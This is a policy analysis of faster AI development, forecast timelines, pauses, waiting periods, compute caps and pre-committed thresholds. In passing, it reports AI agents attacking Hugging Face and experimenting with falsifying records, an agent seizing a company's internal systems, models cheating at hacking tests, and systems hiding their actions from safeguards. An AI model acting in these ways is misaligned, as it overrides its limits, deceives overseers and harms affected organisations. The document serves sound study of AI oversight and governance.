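Reactive tools have less time to work as AI development speeds up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

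Suppose a danger once took 300 days to grow from its first sign to the point of no return. If AI now improves twice as fast, the same danger takes 150 days. Noticing and reporting it still take 83 days, so the time left to respond falls from 217 days to 67. At three times the old pace, 17 days are left.

METR's estimate is the best public evidence on this question, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but the increase is 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from all developers.

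The assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave the speed-up they now infer from METR's report less than a 4% chance. This is a reason to distrust the model's precise dates, though it erred by expecting slower progress.

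The forecasts are sensitive to how well AI learns the parts of research that are hard to measure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the same model and assumes that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a promising result will be useful in the real world. The forecast date for AI that beats top experts then moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. That milestone sounds easier than beating the top experts, so the disagreement is larger than the dates suggest. The panel answered before METR published its assessment, and some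 members might now give earlier dates.

### How the forecast changes the verdict

The next table shows how many times people could complete each process between early December 2026 and the forecast date. One round of noticing and reporting takes 83 days, as it would have in 2026 under California's deadline.

| Forecast | Days left | Rounds of noticing and reporting | Laws at SB 53's pace | Laws at the EU AI Act's pace |
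|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: roughly even odds by the end of 2027 | 391 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ronbodkin: February 2029 | About 790 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 2050 | About 8,400 | About 100 | 23 | 4 |

If the experts are right about 2050, legislators can learn from AI incidents much as regulators learned from air accidents. They can collect reports, pass a law and amend it many times as they see where it fails. A robust core might be enough for a long time, since governments could add stricter rules when the reports justified them.

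If the AI Futures Project is right, legislators have time to pass about one new law, and only if they start almost immediately. Reports would still help companies and officials who already have the power to act, but they would come too late for legislatures to learn much from them.

These dates mark when AI reaches a level of ability, not when a catastrophe becomes unavoidable. That could happen later or never. It could also happen earlier, since a system might cause irreversible harm before it outperforms people at everything.

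### What slowing down gains

Pausing training may gain little time if other research continues. Anthropic delayed its next run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

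The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, progress depends on computing power and "research taste" (judgment about which experiments to run), and it accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. A six-week delay to one training run slows progress only slightly, because computing power grows on a fixed schedule and researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also leaves out the work on security and alignment that Anthropic wanted to do in those six weeks.

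A waiting period before companies can use a new model for AI research gains more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Limiting the computing power used to make models more capable gains even more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on this. In their example, a company now spends 64%.

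| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
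| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

The AI Futures Project or its model produced all of these figures, so they are not independent. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

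Faster reporting looks more useful when the estimates are compared with the timetable. Better noticing and reporting would save 34 days, which is worth more than ten times the delay from Anthropic's six-week postponement. The cap on computing power would gain about a year, roughly what a government would gain by already having the power to halt a project when it needed to use it.

The safety gained from a delay depends on how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. In the model, developing at full speed gives a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Pausing for 12 months at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts this to 15%.

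The 75% is a judgment Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and many researchers would put it far lower. Gan also assumes, without measurement, that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, and the benefit of the pause depends on this number. If the research is half as productive, the same formula gives a risk of about 38% after the pause. If it achieves nothing, the pause slightly raises the risk, because the existing model stays in use for another year.

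A late pause can be harmful for the same reason. In Gan's model, an extra month of delay with safety research at its usual level stops being worthwhile after about month 16 of the 18. By then the existing AI model is dangerous, and little future risk is left for new research to reduce. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to pause only after a clear warning, since clear warnings tend to come late. A pause that also took the dangerous AI model out of use would avoid part of the problem.

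Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying advances in capabilities.

### Whether the core is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely most on the reactive tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted, and better evidence about AI's risks. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. On this view, impressive models in 2027 would not mean that it was too late to react.

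Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this is now the main disagreement. Many people who expect human-level AI soon are not very worried, she suspects, because they expect it to take a long time to transform the physical world. But slow adoption does little to prevent a catastrophe caused by a single system inside the company that built it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that had no customers.

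Amodei would keep the reactive tools and add preventive rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding.

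Amodei would leave liability in place, but he does not think it is enough to ensure safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is not enough, because a company's incentives do not match society's. Amodei also considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though his plan would restrict his own company too.

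The plan may gain less time than Amodei wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the power to block training could delay a particular model for much longer.

Advocates of a halt think neither the core nor Amodei's additions are enough. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

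If Christiano is right that a catastrophe may be less than a year away, a process that takes 443 days could come too late to prevent it. But the case for an immediate halt is much weaker on the slower forecasts, because a long pause would give up years of benefits to avoid a danger that people might have had time to study. Advocates of a halt still want to keep the reactive tools. Lifland, for example, supports Amodei's proposal that companies publicly disclose serious incidents.

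### Thresholds agreed in advance

Pre-committed thresholds tie a sign of danger to a required action before the sign appears. They are a middle course between waiting for harm and stopping now. The rule imposes little burden if the sign never appears, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about the forecast. If the sign does appear, the required action doesn't have to wait a year for a law to pass.

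Many AI companies have adopted a version called an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must have safeguards that stop users from getting such help, or delay the model until the safeguards are ready. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

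The sign can also be an incident. A rule might require that if an agent takes control of a company's internal systems, all similar tests stop until investigators explain how it happened. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have restarted its tests on July 7. An incident report would then trigger a response decided beforehand, instead of starting an argument about what to do.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed five warning levels for loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says the levels should help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene. At Level 3, several serious signs may appear at once, but people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4, people may be losing that ability because the system is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards, and it may already have done real harm. Any mandatory halt should therefore come at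 Level 3 or earlier.

Levels 3 and 4 can be hard to tell apart. In the Hugging Face attack, agents did real harm and experimented with falsifying records, which suggests Level 4. But OpenAI could still stop the tests, which suggests Level 3. Reasonable officials might disagree about the level, so a legally binding rule would need more precise criteria.

Precise signs are hard to choose, and a threshold set too low is useless. Platformer reports that every model in a study of hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. A rule that halted any model caught cheating would therefore halt them all. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

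OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game such a limit, for example with a model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

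A fixed waiting period is easier to check because it does not depend on how dangerous a model looks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model version and let staff use it only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Someone must still decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

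In 2026, Anthropic judged for itself whether it had reached the threshold for one of its early warning signs, which concerned how much AI was accelerating its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version of its report, the company said the factor was plausibly above two overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

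METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July 15 models carried little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the July models had crossed it, nearly four months passed before the company said it had met the threshold, longer than the timetable's 83 days for noticing and reporting. The threshold prompted an outside review but worked too slowly to give timely warning.

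Companies have also weakened their commitments under competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. The same problem would keep companies building AI even if they all heard a fire alarm, and a voluntary threshold does not solve it.

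A law can bind every company in one country, but a threshold that halts development may need to bind rival countries too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country whose AI is six months ahead of a rival's. If the leader stopped alone, the rival would take about 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. That allows a short pause but not the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

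If both countries agree to pause, each needs time to respond in case the other cheats. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts its research later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the leader's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Under the assumed costs of inspection, the agreement is no longer worth keeping once this time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement worthwhile until about month 32, just over halfway through the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement.
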